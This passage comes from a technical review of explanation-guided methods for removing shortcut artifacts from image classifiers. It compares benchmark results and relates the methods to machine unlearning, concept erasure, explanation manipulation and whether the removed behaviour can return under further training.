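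Like DFR, Delzer and Bender's version of CFKD retrained only the last layer, but it reached 94.5% on symmetric Squares, compared with 52.1% for DFR. The main difference was the training data, since CFKD could draw on up to four generated images for each original one. The last layer evidently received enough information about the square. This counts against Delzer and Bender's suggestion that retraining the last layer may not be enough for simple features like brightness, which earlier layers may represent more clearly.

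Retraining the last layer is still limited because it can only reweight the features it receives. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) found that some neurons in a skin-lesion network responded to both the lesion and coloured patches, and that DFR kept some of these mixed neurons.

Group DRO was also at a disadvantage because it normally replaces ordinary training, but here it had to correct networks that had already fitted most of their training images. The study therefore shows how well the two baselines repair trained networks with very little data. Both have done better in earlier studies with hundreds of images in the smallest groups.

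### How reliable is the ranking?

For every method except CFKD, Delzer and Bender chose the settings with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. When a group has only two validation images, one image changes that average by 12.5 percentage points. A network that recognises half of all images of that kind has a one in four chance of getting both right. P-ClArC had at least 52 combinations of layer, class and type of CAV, so some could easily score well by luck. RR-ClArC had even more settings and was very sensitive to them.

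Results varied considerably with the layer chosen. For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, the sixth layer gave the best test results, but the first did best on the validation images. On symmetric Blond, the fourth layer was best, and using the first made the network worse than it was before the correction. The type of CAV could also matter. On Follicles, replacing the selected CAV with a pattern CAV would have raised P-ClArC from 76.6% to 81.1%, above RR-ClArC's 79.8%.

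The researchers repeated the comparison using labels from SpRAy on the five datasets where those labels were usable. The table shows average group accuracy in percent, with the results for true labels in brackets.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 (52.1) | 64.2 (61.3) | 76.1 (78.6) | 86.8 (79.6) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 (73.9) | 76.8 (77.1) | 76.2 (85.2) | 90.4 (92.4) |
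| Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 (57.5) | 59.6 (56.3) | 64.6 (65.9) | 57.0 (68.7) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 (81.8) | 77.0 (81.0) | 76.5 (81.5) | 75.8 (75.1) |
| Follicles | 76.1 (82.7) | 73.5 (79.2) | 78.3 (76.6) | 68.8 (79.8) |

Although SpRAy's labels for Squares were almost perfect, RR-ClArC gained 7 points on the symmetric version and P-ClArC lost 9 on the asymmetric one. Since the study trained only one network per dataset, these shifts give a rough idea of how much a single result can vary by chance. By that standard, the one-point difference between P-ClArC and RR-ClArC on symmetric Squares is too small to be meaningful, but CFKD's 15-point lead there is probably real.

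Where SpRAy's labels were poor, RR-ClArC's performance dropped the most, and on Follicles it fell below that of the uncorrected network. On symmetric Smiling, one of its 20 highest-ranked versions would have done about as well as the best version with true labels, so SpRAy's labels were good enough to correct the network but not to identify the best correction.

CFKD avoided these problems partly because it had a different source of information, a teacher network called an "oracle" that was trained on a balanced version of the same dataset. The share of generated images whose new class the oracle accepted also determined when to stop training. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), which introduced the method, calls such a teacher unsuitable for real use, because anyone with balanced data should train on it directly. However, it reports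 comparable results with human feedback in one experiment.

Users rarely have true group labels either, so the first comparison gave every method information that is rarely available in practice. In the other comparison, the other methods used SpRAy's labels instead of the true ones, but CFKD still had its oracle.

Bender is also the lead author of the 2023 paper, and both researchers contributed to *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. The 2025 paper also reports that CFKD did best, but it uses the same five image collections, so it does not independently confirm the result. In the study's favour, the ClArC methods were tuned more extensively than CFKD, which ran mostly on default settings, and the study reports CFKD's failure on Camelyon17.

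### Methods that use masks

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares methods that learn from marked regions of an image. It tests RRR, CDEP, counterexamples in which the marked pixels are randomised, and three others. RRR-G applies the RRR penalty to Grad-CAM, a coarse heatmap from a late convolutional layer. RBR applies it to explanations based on influence functions, which require second derivatives. HINT rewards attention to the relevant region instead of penalising attention to the artifact.

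On decoy Fashion-MNIST, the uncorrected network reached 58.3% test accuracy, compared with 89.1% for one trained without decoys. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with complete masks, masks covering only part of the correct region, and arbitrarily placed masks.

| Method | Complete | Partial | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| Counterexamples | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |
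| RBR | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| RRR-G | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| CDEP | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| HINT | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |

RRR and counterexamples both restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, but counterexamples depended on complete masks, because the network can still use any part of the decoy that remains in the altered copies. RRR also needed only a few dozen masks, far fewer than counterexamples did.

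Testing a method with arbitrary masks shows whether its gains depend on the feedback. On decoy MNIST, CDEP gained 17.8 points with arbitrary masks and 18.2 with correct ones, so almost none of its benefit came from information about where the decoy was. Some of CDEP's gains in other studies may also have little to do with the feedback.

Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of the decoy region received above-average attribution. On decoy Fashion-MNIST, RRR reduced this share from 25% to 0% when measured with input gradients, which RRR penalises during training. Measured with Grad-CAM, the share fell only from 35% to 24%. Measured with LIME, which explains a prediction by altering parts of the image, it fell from 58% to 27%. A correction can therefore look more complete when researchers check it with the same explanation method they used for training.

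On real skin lesions, no method improved test accuracy, which was already 88.4%. The researchers had removed pictures with coloured patches from the test set, so this result doesn't show whether a patch could still mislead the corrected networks.

Most of these experiments applied the correction from the start of training. When Friedrich and colleagues instead switched it on after 50 epochs, all the methods except CDEP and RBR overcame the decoy. Starting late is closer to correcting a finished network, as Delzer and Bender did.

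### Where the rankings agree

The two comparisons have no method in common, so neither can directly confirm the other's ranking. Counterexamples and CFKD are the most similar methods across the two. Both add images in which the artifact no longer predicts the label, and both did well when the feedback was reliable.

RRR did better than CDEP on decoy images in comparisons by Friedrich et al., Heo et al. and Rieger et al. This agreement is fairly convincing because Rieger et al. invented CDEP and still found RRR better. The evidence is less clear for real skin lesions.

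RR-ClArC usually did better than P-ClArC, both in its inventors' tests and on eight of Delzer and Bender's nine datasets. But with SpRAy's labels, P-ClArC did better on three of five datasets. Pattern CAVs usually worked better than classifier weights. Pahde and colleagues had also found this, although all types of CAV gave similar accuracy in their test with real band-aids.

Results for P-ClArC conflict more. P-ClArC raised average group accuracy on all nine datasets in Delzer and Bender. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) compared it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with A-ClArC, ordinary fine-tuning and the paper's own new method, which did best. P-ClArC narrowed the accuracy gap between images with and without the artifact, but reduced accuracy on clean images to a level the paper calls unacceptable. A-ClArC also lowered accuracy on both kinds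 of image.

This matches the damage to valid features that Bareeva and colleagues found. The fine-tuning that Delzer and Bender added may have repaired some of that damage. Their tasks also had only two classes, so the projection had fewer valid features to disturb.

### Pruning is missing from the benchmarks

No published benchmark appears to compare relevance pruning directly with ClArC, RRR and the group-based methods. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists pruning among the ways to correct a trained network, but neither comparison above includes it.

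*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) comes closest to a side-by-side test, comparing pruning with retraining on skin lesion images. The researchers identified 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer as responding to rulers, plasters or red skin, and pruned them without retraining. For the retraining approach, they removed training images with these artifacts and randomly pasted artificial versions onto other images during training. Both approaches slightly improved accuracy on clean images, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

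The pruned network was only slightly less sensitive than the original to the artifacts when they were inserted into test images. Other neurons may have carried the same information. But the researchers chose which neurons to prune by the concepts those neurons represented, not by their relevance to the wrong predictions, so a differential relevance score might have selected a different set.

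## In what sense are these methods unlearning?

Anders and colleagues call ClArC an "unlearning framework", and Chang and colleagues also use "unlearning" for removing a class by pruning. Machine unlearning researchers usually define the term more narrowly, and most explanation-guided methods do not aim to meet that definition.

### Exact, approximate and behavioural unlearning

Much of the early work on unlearning concerned privacy. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, and a company may already have trained a model on that data. The obvious solution is to delete the data, known as the forget set, and retrain the model from scratch. Training is partly random, so retraining gives slightly different weights each time. A method therefore achieves exact unlearning if its results have the same probability distribution as the results of retraining:

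$$\mathcal U(\mathcal A(D), S, D) \overset{d}{=} \mathcal A(D \setminus S).$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the training algorithm, $D$ the training data, $S$ the forget set, and $\mathcal U$ the unlearning method, which starts from the trained model. According to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the only known way to achieve this for deep networks is to retrain at least part of the model.

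Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions be close. The usual definition borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits what a result can reveal about any one person. For every set $R$ of possible models, it requires

$$\Pr[\mathcal A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal U(\mathcal A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same with the two probabilities swapped. If retraining produces a model in $R$ 10% of the time, then with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ the unlearning method must do so between 8.1% and 12.1% of the time. Setting both numbers to zero gives exact unlearning. Researchers generally don't know $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for the methods they use on deep networks, and *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) notes that most work tests closeness empirically instead of proving it.

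Closeness also depends on whether one compares the models' weights or their behaviour. *Unrolling SGD* (2021) points out that this ambiguity affects even the exact definition. For example, one can rescale two neighbouring ReLU layers so that the changes cancel out, which alters the weights but not the predictions.

The behavioural standard requires only that the unwanted output stop, so it needs no retrained model. *Position* (2026) argues that research on language models overuses the term "machine unlearning". Meeting the behavioural standard alone does not count as machine unlearning under that paper's definition, which requires a precisely specified forget set and retraining as the baseline.

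A method can meet one standard and fail the other. If the forget set is 100 cat photographs out of several thousand, a network retrained without those photographs will still recognise most of the cats in them, so exact unlearning hardly changes the output. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of removal "untraining" and proposes keeping "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour on the basis of some examples of it. The reference is then $\mathcal A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, a model trained without any examples of that concept or behaviour. This definition does not cover general abilities such as edge detection, which a network can learn from so many kinds of image that there is no natural set to delete.

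### What the explanation-guided methods aim for

Under this definition, unlearning the copyright tag would mean deleting every tagged horse picture and retraining. Anders and colleagues call this approach naive because the deleted pictures also contain valid evidence of horses, and because retraining a large network may be too expensive. Their objection is reasonable, but deletion can work well when the artifact is rare. In the skin-lesion test by Rieger and colleagues, leaving out the images with coloured patches achieved more than half of CDEP's gain.

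For an artifact, a better reference would be a network trained on the same pictures without it. Friedrich and colleagues had such a network for decoy Fashion-MNIST, and RRR brought the network trained with decoys to about the same accuracy, though similar accuracy doesn't show that the two networks worked the same way.

Anders and colleagues say that ClArC reduces Clever Hans behaviour and makes a network less sensitive to an artifact. This is a more modest claim than the word "unlearning" suggests, because they do not claim to remove the influence of any training image. Their survey of "feature unlearning" also includes RRR, CDEP and a method that attaches an artifact detector to the network, then trains the network to minimise the information it shares with the detector. They warn that methods which add a penalty to the loss cannot guarantee a real correction, because a network can produce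 almost any heatmap without changing its predictions.

| Method | Target | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance pruning for compression | None | None, since the aim is to preserve performance |
| Relevance pruning of one class | Class | Approximate, judged by accuracy |
| Pruning by differential score | Behaviour, such as toxic text | Behavioural |
| EGEM | Any response that the approved examples do not need | Behavioural |
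| ClArC | Feature | Behavioural |
| RRR and CDEP | Feature | Behavioural, usually applied from the start of training |

None of these methods targets individual training images. The work on toxic text had no forget set in the original sense, because the 93 prompts served to provoke toxic output and need not have been in the model's training data. RRR and CDEP often prevent a network from learning a shortcut, so in those cases there is nothing to unlearn.

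P-ClArC is closer to what Triantafillou and colleagues call concept erasure, which removes a concept from a network's internal representations. They note that such methods may guarantee only that certain predictors, such as linear classifiers, cannot recover the concept, and that erasure does not require the weights to match those of a retrained network.

### Saliency Unlearning

Two later methods from the unlearning literature also use gradients to choose which weights to change. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, introduced Saliency Unlearning, which selects weight $\theta_i$ if

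$$\left| \frac{\partial \ell_f}{\partial \theta_i} \right| \ge \gamma,$$

where $\ell_f$ is the original network's loss on the forget set. The threshold $\gamma$ is usually the median, so half of the weights can change and the rest stay fixed. SalUn then gives the forgotten images random wrong labels and trains the selected weights on them, together with the correctly labelled remaining data. The selection rule ignores whether a weight also matters for the remaining data, so the training has to protect performance there.

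The main test was to make a ResNet-18 forget a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The table includes a membership inference attack, which predicts from a network's outputs whether an image was in its training data. The best result in each column is the one closest to retraining, and the gap is the average difference from retraining over the four measures.

| Method | Accuracy, forgotten images (%) | Accuracy, remaining images (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Membership attack (%) | Gap (points) | Minutes |
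|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.8 | 100.0 | 94.3 | 12.9 | 0 | 43.3 |
| Fine-tuning on remaining images | 99.4 | 99.9 | 94.1 | 2.7 | 3.78 | 2.4 |
| Random labels, without selection | 92.4 | 99.7 | 92.8 | 37.4 | 7.15 | 2.6 |
| Sparse unlearning | 95.8 | 97.7 | 91.6 | 9.8 | 2.26 | 2.4 |
| SalUn | 97.2 | 99.6 | 93.9 | 14.4 | 1.15 | 2.7 |

When the forget set grew to half of the data, SalUn's gap rose to 2.65 points but was still the smallest. The abstract reports a gap of 0.2%, which appears to be the difference in accuracy on the forgotten images in this harder test. On the remaining images, SalUn's accuracy was 5.7 points below the retrained network's.

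Fan and colleagues also applied SalUn to the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. They asked the edited models for pictures of a forgotten class, such as a church or a golf ball, and checked the results with a separate classifier. On average, 99.8% of the pictures did not show the class, compared with 99.4% for an earlier method, Erased Stable Diffusion. Retraining Stable Diffusion would have required too much computation, so they used the behavioural standard for this test. To remove nudity, they generated the forget set with the model itself, using the prompt "a photo of a nude person". Researchers can therefore use the same algorithm to seek approximate unlearning in a classifier and behavioural unlearning in an image generator.

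### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) needs no further training. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, measure the importance $F_i$ of each weight by its Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability. They begin with a simple pruning rule that deletes every weight with any importance for the forget set. This would ruin the network, because most weights matter at least slightly for almost any data. SSD therefore selects only weights that are much more important for the forget set than for the training data as a whole:

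$$F_i^{\text{forget}} > \alpha F_i^{\text{all}}.$$

It then shrinks them instead of deleting them:

$$\theta_i' = \min\!\left( \frac{\lambda F_i^{\text{all}}}{F_i^{\text{forget}}},\, 1 \right) \theta_i .$$

For most ResNet-18 tests, $\alpha$ was 10 and $\lambda$ was 1. With these settings, a weight that is 20 times as important for the forget set shrinks to 5% of its size, while one that is 8 times as important does not change. Every selected weight shrinks to less than a tenth of its size, so the result is close to pruning.

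SSD divides one importance by the other, whereas the differential relevance score subtracts them. Division separates class-specific units from shared ones more clearly. In the earlier invented example, the ratio of unwanted to general relevance is 7 for the class-specific unit and 1.25 for the shared one.

The table shows results for ResNet-18, with accuracies in percent. CIFAR-20 has the same images as CIFAR-100 but groups the 100 classes under 20 broader labels, such as "vehicles".

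| Forget set | Forgotten images: original | Retrained | SSD | Remaining images: original | Retrained | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets, CIFAR-100 | 80.9 | 0 | 0 | 76.3 | 72.8 | 74.5 |
| Babies, CIFAR-100 | 72.5 | 0 | 0 | 76.4 | 73.1 | 44.1 |
| Rockets, CIFAR-20 | 79.3 | 10.7 | 2.2 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 82.4 |
| Sea, CIFAR-20 | 96.3 | 91.5 | 75.4 | 82.4 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| Babies, CIFAR-20 | 87.0 | 80.0 | 8.9 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 79.3 |
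| 100 random images, CIFAR-10 | 95.3 | 94.1 | 93.6 | 90.7 | 91.5 | 88.7 |

Zero accuracy on the removed data is not always the goal. A network retrained without the sea pictures still gives 91.5% of them the right broad label, because it has learned from similar scenes. Foster and colleagues warn that forcing a network to be wrong can reveal what someone tried to hide. If a network recognises other aircraft but labels one Boeing a mushroom, an attacker can guess that someone tampered with that example.

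SSD closely matched retraining when it was used to forget the rocket class in CIFAR-100, and it changed only 1.7% of the weights. It took 120 seconds, including about 111 to load and evaluate the network, while retraining took 1,805. Forgetting the baby class was much harder. With the standard settings, the CIFAR-100 network lost 32 points of accuracy on the other classes, although raising $\alpha$ to 20 recovered most of the loss. In CIFAR-20, SSD made the network fail on images of babies that a retrained network would have labelled correctly. The researchers had tuned the settings on only two classes, rockets and one group of vehicles, and they acknowledge that there is no mathematical guarantee that SSD achieves unlearning.

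Later research has studied incomplete forget sets. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Goel and colleagues, in which methods designed for a complete forget set failed badly when researchers had found only some of the corrupted data. In 2025, Schoepf, a co-developer of SSD, and colleagues studied how the regularity of the corruption affects whether removal extends to the undiscovered examples. Artifacts pose the same problem, because SpRAy may find only some of the tagged images. A CAV can help, since a direction estimated from some tagged images also applies to the others.

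### Shared ideas and documented influence

SalUn, SSD and relevance pruning all score the parts of a network on chosen examples and then change the parts with the highest or lowest scores. This resemblance does not mean that SalUn and SSD were derived from relevance pruning or ClArC. Fan and colleagues say that an explanation method, gradient-based saliency maps for input images, inspired SalUn's weight scores, and they cite the work on integrated gradients. But they cite no papers on LRP, relevance pruning, ClArC or RRR.

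Judging by the published record, SSD developed from older work on pruning and gradients, in parallel with explanation-based methods. Foster and colleagues present it as an improved pruning rule and cite *Optimal Brain Damage*, a pruning paper from 1989. They also build on an earlier unlearning method that adds noise to weights according to their Fisher information, and on research that uses Fisher information to stop networks from forgetting old tasks. They cite no papers on explanation methods, though indirect influence remains possible. In 2024, Chang and colleagues connected the two lines of work by using LRP to remove a class and discussing SSD as an earlier method.

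### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

All these methods assume that a score which locates a behaviour also shows where to change the network. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, completes correctly. They used causal tracing to locate each fact, such as the city a landmark is in. This method adds noise to the model's representation of the landmark's name so that the model no longer gives the answer. It then restores the original activations in a few adjacent layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

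They then edited each fact at several different layers with ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one layer to produce a new answer. Edits were no more successful in the layers where tracing had located the fact. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

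ROME succeeded so often, with an average score of 99% at layer 6, that it left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact by making the true answer less likely, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what another layer stores.

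The study's findings do not transfer directly to artifacts in classifiers. Hase and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for other kinds of knowledge, larger models or other methods of locating and editing. They compared whole layers, whereas relevance pruning also chooses units within a layer. ROME also writes in a new answer rather than removing something, as pruning and projection do. The choice of which weights or direction to edit clearly matters in some of these edits. When Fan and colleagues replaced SalUn's selected weights with random ones in an image generator, the pictures of other classes got worse. Projecting out a random direction instead of the CAV also lowered accuracy in the MNIST tests of P-ClArC.

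Other results from classifiers resemble those of Hase and colleagues. When Yeom and colleagues pruned small networks by relevance or by weight magnitude, the two methods removed very different units, but the resulting accuracy was about the same. In the SemanticLens study, pruning the neurons that responded to artifacts made the network only slightly less sensitive to them.

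## Does the removed behaviour actually disappear?

Researchers who report that they have removed an artifact may be making any of four claims:

1. **Explanation:** heatmaps no longer highlight the artifact.
2. **Use:** inserting the artifact into an image no longer changes the output.
3. **Encoding:** a newly trained classifier cannot tell from the network's activations whether the artifact is present.
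4. **Recovery:** further training does not bring the behaviour back.

Each claim needs its own test, because a network can pass one and fail another. Nearly all the evidence on the methods covered so far concerns the first two claims.

### Heatmaps can change while predictions stay the same

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, deliberately changed networks' heatmaps while keeping their predictions almost the same. They fine-tuned each network with the loss

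$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{explanation}},$$

where the first term is the ordinary classification loss and the second is a penalty on the explanation. RRR's loss has the same form. In one version, the penalty was the total attribution on the pixels that had scored highest in the original network. This amounts to masking the very pixels that the network relies on most.

The table shows this version's ImageNet results, with LRP as the penalised explanation. The last three columns give the percentage of 10,000 validation images on which the attribution of those pixels fell below a set threshold, measured with three explanation methods.

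| Network | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | LRP | Grad-CAM | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.4 | 71.6 | 96.3 | 31.5 | 9.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 73.7 | 61.5 | 46.3 | 19.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 62.3 | 66.7 |

The fine-tuning might have changed what the networks used, in which case the new heatmaps would be correct. To check this, the researchers took a DenseNet-121 that they had fine-tuned with a penalty on Grad-CAM, perturbed the pixels of each image in order of importance, and recorded how far the class score fell. They found that the altered network was still using the pixels highlighted by the original heatmaps. Perturbing pixels in the order given by those heatmaps lowered the scores of the original and altered networks almost identically, while the order given by the new heatmaps lowered the scores less than a random order did.

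Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why this is possible. Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds the tax paid as a third feature, which is always 40% of income, and changes the score to

$$0.9\,x_{\text{gender}} + 0.1\,x_{\text{income}} + 1000\,(0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{tax}}).$$

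The bracket is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, which makes gender look irrelevant.

Images offer far more room for such changes. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel arrays. Training determines the network's output only there, so the slopes in directions leading away from natural images are almost unconstrained. If the data vary in $d$ dimensions and each input has $D$ features, then some network gives the same outputs on all the data while its explanations, after rescaling, match a chosen target to within a mean squared error of $d/D$. The proof covers gradients, gradient times input, and LRP with the epsilon rule. In experiments on small images, training networks to show the number 42 in their heatmaps changed accuracy by only about 0.2%.

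Changing the image can have the same effect. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made barely visible changes to 100 ImageNet pictures so that a picture of a dog, for example, got the heatmap of a cat. This worked for all six explanation methods they tried, including LRP, without changing the predicted class. They trace the problem to the sharp bends that ReLU units put into a network's output. Nobody tampers with the images when checking a corrected network, but the result shows that two nearly identical pictures can have very different heatmaps, which is a reason not to rely on a few examples.

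Findings like these prompted Anders and colleagues to warn, in the ClArC paper, about corrections that rely on an extra loss term. The flat-gradient example for RRR showed how a correction made in good faith could go wrong in a similar way. But the people in these experiments set out to deceive, and RRR restored accuracy on several decoy datasets, which it could not have done by altering heatmaps alone.

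Better explanation methods make it harder to hide behaviour that a network still has. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues keep only the part of each explanation that lies along directions in which the data vary. This largely undid their own manipulation, but estimating those directions for CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four GPUs. Dombrowski and colleagues replace the ReLUs with a smoother function when computing the explanation. Another option is to check the network with an explanation method that wasn't used in training. On VGG-19, training with a penalty on LRP explanations rarely made gradient explanations misleading, but on DenseNet-121 it made them misleading more often than the LRP explanations themselves.

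### Inserting the artifact

Comparing the output with and without the artifact avoids heatmaps altogether. If $h(x)$ is a clean image $x$ with the artifact added, Anders and colleagues define a network's sensitivity to the artifact as the average change in its output $f$ over a set $X^-$ of clean images:

$$S = \frac{1}{|X^-|} \sum_{x \in X^-} \lVert f(h(x)) - f(x) \rVert .$$

This is stricter than comparing accuracies, because accuracy changes only when a prediction flips. If the artifact adds 1 to a class score that leads by 5, accuracy stays the same even though the network still responds to the artifact.

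The result depends on how $h$ represents the artifact. Pasting a real watermark into the image is a fairer test than adding the CAV, because P-ClArC cancels out the added CAV regardless of what it represents. But pasting tests only the versions of the artifact that someone thought to paste. A network might ignore a tag in the lower left corner and still respond to one at the top. It is also hard to paste a pacemaker into an X-ray with all its usual surroundings.

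Comparing accuracy across groups of real images avoids inserting the artifact artificially, but the groups may also differ in other ways. By both measures, the better corrections considerably reduce dependence on the artifact, but gaps between groups often remain, as Delzer and Bender found.

### What linear erasure removes

Anders and colleagues say that P-ClArC suppresses an artifact rather than truly unlearning it, because the network's weights never adapt. All the ClArC methods leave the layers before the CAV unchanged, so a classifier can still read anything from those layers that it could read before the correction. The CAV can no longer detect the artifact in the projected activations, but a newly trained classifier might.

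*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at detecting the artifact if and only if images with and without it have the same average activations. The paper calls this linear guardedness. Equal averages are sufficient because, for any convex loss, replacing each image's activations with its group's average cannot increase a linear classifier's expected loss. After the replacement, every image has the same activations, so the classifier can do no better than a constant guess.

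If $d$ is the difference between the two averages, P-ClArC changes it to $(I - vv^T)d$, which is zero only if the CAV $v$ points along $d$. A pattern CAV does, at least on the images used to compute it, but classifier weights usually don't. In the earlier example, where a tag raised the first of two units and brightness raised both, projecting out the classifier's direction (1, −1) left a tag effect of (0.5, 0.5), which a new linear classifier could find. Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that a classifier trained to detect a concept is likely to use unrelated features as well, even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Removing what the classifier uses can then leave part of the concept in place and destroy features that the task needs.

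The method that *LEACE* introduces, Least-squares Concept Erasure, equalises the averages while changing the activations as little as possible. For an artifact that is either present or absent, with $\mu$ as the overall average and $\Sigma$ as the covariance of the activations (assumed invertible), its formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{d^T \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{d^T \Sigma^{-1} d}\, d .$$

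The fraction estimates how much of the artifact an image contains, and the formula subtracts that amount along $d$. The formula combines both kinds of CAV: it measures the artifact with weights like a classifier's and removes it with the pattern. In the tag example, the measurement is approximately $x_1 - x_2$, up to a constant. Brightness raises both units equally and cancels out, so the edit preserves differences in brightness. P-ClArC with the pattern CAV (1, 0) would set the first unit to a fixed value and lose the brightness information in it.

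Nonlinear classifiers can still detect an artifact after linear erasure. Suppose a unit's value $x$ is 0 for every clean image, and 1 or −1 equally often for images with the artifact. The average is 0 in both groups, so no linear classifier can detect the artifact. But $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is 0 for clean images and 1 for the others, and the network's next layer can compute this sum. Later layers may therefore still use an artifact that was erased from one layer. *LEACE* also describes "concept scrubbing", which applies the erasure at every layer in turn. A single erasure directly before the final linear layer is enough to keep the artifact from shifting the average class scores.

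The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. A linear classifier trained and tested on that data will score at chance by construction, so its score provides no evidence about new images.

### Why an artifact cannot vanish completely

When an attribute such as an artifact is correlated with the class, someone who knows the class can already guess the attribute. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between detecting the attribute across all images and detecting it among images of the same class. The paper proves that linear erasure cannot prevent both unless it also removes the linear signal for the class.

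The proof needs only averages. Suppose that the tag makes no difference to the average activations within either class, which are $m_1$ for horses and $m_0$ for cars. If a share $\pi_1$ of tagged images and a share $\pi_0$ of untagged images are horses, the difference between the averages of all tagged and all untagged images is

$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0).$$

It can be zero only if the tag is equally common in both classes or if horses and cars have the same average. An artifact is by definition more common in one class, so the averages would have to be the same, and then no linear classifier could tell horses from cars better than chance.

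The invented test set from the beginning shows what goes wrong. Of its tagged images, 90% are horses, and of its untagged images, 10% are. Give each image two coordinates, $h = 1$ for a horse and $t = 1$ for a tag, with zeros otherwise. The tagged images average (0.9, 1) and the untagged ones (0.1, 0), so the eraser removes the direction (0.8, 1). The only information left is $h - 0.8t$:

| Image | $h$ | $t$ | After erasing across all images | After erasing within each class |
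|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with the tag | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Horse without the tag | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Car with the tag | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Car without the tag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth column, tagged and untagged images both average 0.1, so the erasure has succeeded by the usual standard. Among horses, however, the tag is still perfectly detectable, because it lowers the value from 1 to 0.2. The erasure has also moved the most common images, tagged horses and untagged cars, closer together. They used to differ by 1 and now differ by 0.2, so a little noise would mix them up. Erasing only the difference within each class, (0, 1), avoids both problems. The tag can then be guessed only from the class. This supports Delzer and Bender's advice to compute a CAV from images of one class.

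He and colleagues tested this on 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA portraits, using four image encoders. After standard erasure, the erased attribute was still detectable within classes for all four encoders. The stronger the correlation between the two attributes, the more the results of an ordinary test across all images differed from those of a test within classes.

They also used chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Across all the erased images, detecting the tube was less accurate than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Erasing within diagnoses recovered most of the linear accuracy on the main task that standard erasure had lost, without substantially increasing leakage. This work aims at privacy, so it doesn't show whether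 a classifier would use the remaining traces.

### A network can ignore what it encodes

Last-layer retraining shows that a network can depend less on an artifact while still encoding it. Deep Feature Reweighting and CFKD made some of Delzer and Bender's networks less dependent on a misleading feature without changing any earlier layer. On symmetric Squares, the corrected last layer received the same activations that the original had used to detect the background's brightness, so those activations must still have contained that information in a form a linear classifier could use.

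The corrected networks would therefore largely pass the insertion test but fail the decoding test. Only the insertion result matters directly for recognising squares. The decoding result matters if someone trains the network further, because the new training can use everything the earlier layers still encode.

### Recovery through further training

Suppose an artifact activates two units, each with the value 1, which feed a class score through weights of 9 and 1. The artifact adds 10 to the score. Relevance pruning would identify and delete the first unit, but further training could then restore the effect through the second.

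| Stage | Weight of first unit | Weight of second unit | Effect of the artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| After pruning | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After further training | 0 | 10 | 10 |

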